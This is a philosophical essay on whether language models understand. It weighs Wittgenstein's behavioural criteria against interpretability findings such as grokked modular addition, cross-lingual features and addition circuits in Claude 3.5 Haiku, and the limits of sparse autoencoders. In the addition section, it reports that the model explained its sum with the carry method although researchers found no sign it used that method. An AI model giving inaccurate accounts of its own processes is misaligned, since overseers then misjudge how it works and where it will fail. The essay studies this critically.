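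This is a good reply, but it doesn't count against Wittgenstein's view of criteria, which is that behaviour justifies us in applying a word only in suitable circumstances. The man who recites a memorised Russian sentence is a small version of Block's machine, although another page of Russian would expose him and nothing typed during the hour would expose the machine.

Nobody could build this machine. Block cites an estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's test takes a hundred sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If his opponents add that an intelligent system must avoid such an explosion of possibilities, they have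 accepted his point, because they are now setting a condition on what happens inside the system.

Both replies succeed against his opponents, but we can still trust ordinary evidence. If no table could cover an hour's conversation, then an hour of sensible answers to questions nobody foresaw is good evidence that something other than a table is producing them. A language model with a trillion adjustable numbers can't have stored 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. It may still have stored some of its answers, so in practice we need to find out which ones.

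### From memorised sums to a rule

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe an experiment in which a network began with something like a table and gave it up. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers on a circle of 113, like hours on a clock. On this circle 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on others, as a pupil would who had learned the sums by heart. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on new ones rose to nearly 100 per cent. (The training also penalised large adjustable numbers, which favours one compact rule over many memorised cases.)

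When the researchers examined the network, they found that it was treating each number as a rotation. To add *a* and *b*, it rotates by one and then the other, and gives each possible answer *c* a score that is highest when *c* is where the rotation ends. In simplified form, the score is

```
score(c) = sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113) over several values of k
```

Here *k* is how many times faster a given circle turns than the basic circle. The network used five circles. We can see why one isn't enough by trying 55 + 71 on two circles, with speeds of 1 and 40 chosen for illustration.

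| Candidate answer | *k* = 1 | *k* = 40 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 12 | 0.998 | −0.608 | 0.391 |
| 61 | −0.890 | 0.998 | 0.108 |

The slow circle hardly separates 13 from 12, and the fast one hardly separates 13 from 61, but together they clearly favour 13.

Looking inside tells us a great deal in this case, because the circles explain why the network gets new sums right. Even before anyone knew about the circles, its answers to those sums showed that it had stopped relying on memory. Its answers to the training sums couldn't show this, because they were right both before and after the change.

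### One feature in several languages

It is much harder to see what a large model is doing, because a single unit in the network usually takes part in many unrelated jobs. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in 2024. They worked in four steps:

1. They trained a substitute for part of the model, which does roughly the same work with 30 million features. A feature is a unit that is usually inactive and often responds to something recognisable, such as a word or a topic.
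2. They labelled features by looking at the texts in which they were active.
3. For a given question, they traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.
4. They went back to the original model, suppressed or strengthened some of these features, and checked whether the answer changed as expected.

The fourth step matters most because a feature that is active whenever a text mentions size might have no effect on what the model does. If changing the feature changes the model's answer, the feature has some effect.

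Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much the same features were mainly responsible for the answer in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English question, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the question was asked in. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.

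So the model doesn't handle "small" in three unconnected ways, one for each language, which supports the idea that it has one concept with three words for it. English seems to be its default, though, and the researchers had to give the synonym features about six times their usual strength. The model was also doing the same thing with the concept in all three languages. To find out whether one concept serves many uses, we would need to know whether these features also matter when the model says that a flat is too small for a family of five, or explains what "small" means.

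### Thirty-six and fifty-nine

The study of addition gives better evidence of one feature with many uses. When the model adds 36 and 59, one route estimates that the answer is near 92. Another finds that the last digit is 5, using a feature for sums in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

Lindsey and colleagues found the same 6-and-9 feature in texts that didn't look like arithmetic, including a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995, the year volume 36 came out. The feature helped the model predict that year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. A teacher would be impressed if a pupil used what she had learned about addition to date a journal, and here they could check that the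 model was using the same feature it uses for arithmetic.

They also asked the model how it had got 95. Its answer was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. They suggest that it learned to explain sums from people's explanations, and learned to do them separately.

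The model may still understand addition, since plenty of people add 36 and 59 by adding 60 and taking away 1. Its reply is a good explanation of why the answer is 95, so it is some evidence that the model knows the school method, even though it is false as a report of what the model did. Explaining is one of the criteria for understanding, but an observer who takes this explanation as a description of the process will misjudge which mistakes the model is likely to make.

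Suppose the rough route had produced 88 instead of 92. The nearest number ending in 5 would then be 85, which is also the answer a child gets by forgetting to carry. But the child will get 32 + 56 right, because there is nothing to carry, while a model with a poor rough estimate might answer 78 or 98. If this is how the model adds, we should test it on easy sums like this one, even if a teacher wouldn't bother to ask them.

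We shouldn't rely too heavily on these findings. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the questions they tried, and that the examples they present are the successes. Their diagrams are also simplified pictures of an imperfect substitute for the model.

### A committee of mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz use results of this kind to distinguish three levels of understanding. They start from Wittgenstein's remark that understanding consists in "seeing connections" and ask what a model connects.

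At the first level, which they call conceptual understanding, a model connects different appearances of the same thing. Their main example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active for various descriptions of the bridge, in several languages, and for pictures of it, and it was strongly active only in those cases. When researchers at Anthropic fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said that it was the bridge.

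At the second level, the model connects things with facts about them and tracks those facts as they change. A network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello had an internal record of which squares were occupied and by which player. When researchers altered this record, the network produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. At the third level, the model finds a principle that unites many facts, as the small network did with its circles.

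The levels are useful, but the first is easier to meet than it sounds. Brandom's parrot presumably has something in its brain that responds to red things and causes it to say "That's red", and altering this would alter what it says. Beckmann and Queloz partly answer this by pointing out that models also link features to one another, such as "cat" to "mammal". They also endorse a tradition that holds that nobody grasps "bachelor" without grasping its links to "man" and "unmarried". But a speaker can have a concept without one of its central links, so a missing link inside a model wouldn't show that the model lacks the concept.

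Their caution is more important than their levels. A model usually has many mechanisms for a task, of very different quality, and runs them at the same time. Some reproduce memorised text, some are crude shortcuts, and some are like the circles. Beckmann and Queloz compare the result to the verdict of a huge committee whose members mostly work alone. In the last few moves of a game, even the Othello network seemed to rely less on its record of the board, perhaps because simpler rules were then enough.

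A model can contain a good mechanism and still give a bad answer. Researchers have found a part of some models that correctly identifies whether a conclusion follows from its premises. But the models are more likely to reject a valid argument if its premises are absurd, such as that all vegetables are institutions, because other mechanisms respond to the absurdity. Looking inside such a model gives us some reason to treat these errors as slips, and to say that the model can tell what follows from what but is sometimes distracted, as people are when an argument leads to a conclusion they dislike.

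Beckmann and Queloz infer that behaviour which would justify saying that a person understands may not justify saying that a model does. That seems right if the behaviour is a few correct answers, since a memorised answer and a worked-out one look the same. But a model's use of several mechanisms isn't itself a reason to doubt that it understands. A shopkeeper may know some prices by heart, work out others and guess the rest, and she understands prices very well if she knows when a guess isn't good enough. Beckmann and Queloz think models are worse than people at overriding their own shortcuts. If so, this should show in the models' answers to harder questions.

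### How many features a word has

Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary whose size researchers choose. If one feature corresponded to all the uses of a word, and only those, we could perhaps infer that the model had a single concept. Three papers from 2026 on sparse autoencoders suggest that this will be difficult.

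In *MetaSAEs* (2026), a standard dictionary had one feature for "cookies" that covered both biscuits and the files websites store on a computer. It also had one feature for three uses of "let", including the suggestion in "Let's go" and the permission in "let him go". A dictionary trained differently gave each use of "let" its own feature. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports a feature in a small dictionary that mixes the word "transform", the Transformers films and toys, electrical transformers and the idea of change. A much larger dictionary had a broader feature for change, which was active in many texts where the mixed feature was not.

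*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines two ways the count can go wrong. In splitting, a larger dictionary has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature. In absorption, a general feature stays inactive in some cases it should cover. For example, a feature for animals might not respond to dogs because a feature for dogs responds instead.

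This shows that the number of features researchers find for a word depends partly on the tool, not that a model lacks a single concept of, say, permission. We also need to know which uses of a word belong together before we can say whether a tool has grouped them correctly. One feature for both kinds of cookie is a fault because biscuits and computer files are different things. We know that from how people use the word, and couldn't have learned it from the dictionary of features.

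### Seeds without a plan

In section 149 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein considers the idea that knowing the alphabet is a state of some apparatus, perhaps the brain, which explains what the person does. He objects that there should then be two different criteria for the state, one of which would be knowledge of how the apparatus is built, apart from what it does. We have no such knowledge when we say that a child knows her letters, and we judge by listening to her recite them.

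In section 608 of *Zettel* he goes further and says "no supposition seems to me more natural" than that no process in the brain corresponds to thinking. He compares thoughts to plants. A certain kind of seed always produces the kind of plant it came from, yet perhaps nothing in the seed corresponds to the plant, in which case nobody could work out from the seed alone what would grow.

This guess was wrong about seeds, since their genes differ in ways that biologists can read. It also looks wrong about language models, at least for the opposites and sums that researchers have traced. But the objection doesn't depend on the guess. Lindsey and colleagues learned little about how the model answered most of the questions they tried, and nobody concluded that it had failed to understand those questions. Whether it answered them well doesn't depend on what the diagrams looked like.

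Finding a mechanism also doesn't establish which answers are correct. Suppose researchers found a circuit that made a model, when told to "add 2", write 1004 after 1000. They could explain exactly why the model wrote 1004, but the answer would still be wrong, and they would know this from arithmetic. A machine's design is an imperfect guide even to its behavior. Wittgenstein remarks that when we think of a machine's movements as fixed in advance, we forget that its parts may bend, break off or melt. In a language model, the corresponding danger is that a different mechanism will determine the output.

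The best reply to Wittgenstein is that knowing the mechanism lets us predict uses we haven't tested. Once we know Jones's method, we know that he will play badly against a single grandmaster, although we have never seen him do it. The circles give us reason to expect the small network to get untested sums right. Such predictions are most useful with potemkins, because knowing the mechanism can partly make up for our inexperience with language models' mistakes.

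The objection and the reply are compatible, because Wittgenstein is asking what we mean when we say that someone understands, while the reply is about how to predict what a system will do.

### A symptom that can overrule a criterion

Internal evidence is therefore a symptom. Researchers had to discover by experiment that certain features accompany giving the opposite of a word, and they recognised these as features for "opposite" only because they already knew what giving an opposite is.

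Some symptoms matter more than others, however, and evidence that a system only looks up stored replies is an unusual one. We know from the meaning of "understand", not from experiments, that reciting a prepared answer isn't a sign of understanding. So if we found Aunt Bertha's tapes inside a chatbot, we would be right to withdraw our claim that it understands, however good its conversation had been. Good answers are grounds for that claim only in certain circumstances, and the tapes would show that those circumstances were missing.

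Finding a promising mechanism inside a model isn't enough to show that the model has mastered a concept. If a model had a clear feature for "half" but couldn't share out sweets on paper, continue a recipe for half the guests or say what half of ten is, we wouldn't say it had mastered the concept. We might say it had the beginnings of mastery, and look for whatever was getting in the way.

This could change if people one day defined understanding in machines by a kind of mechanism, as doctors have come to define some diseases by what was once only a symptom. They would need a mechanism that different laboratories could find and agree on. At present, two laboratories that chose dictionaries of different sizes could disagree about whether the same model had a feature for change.
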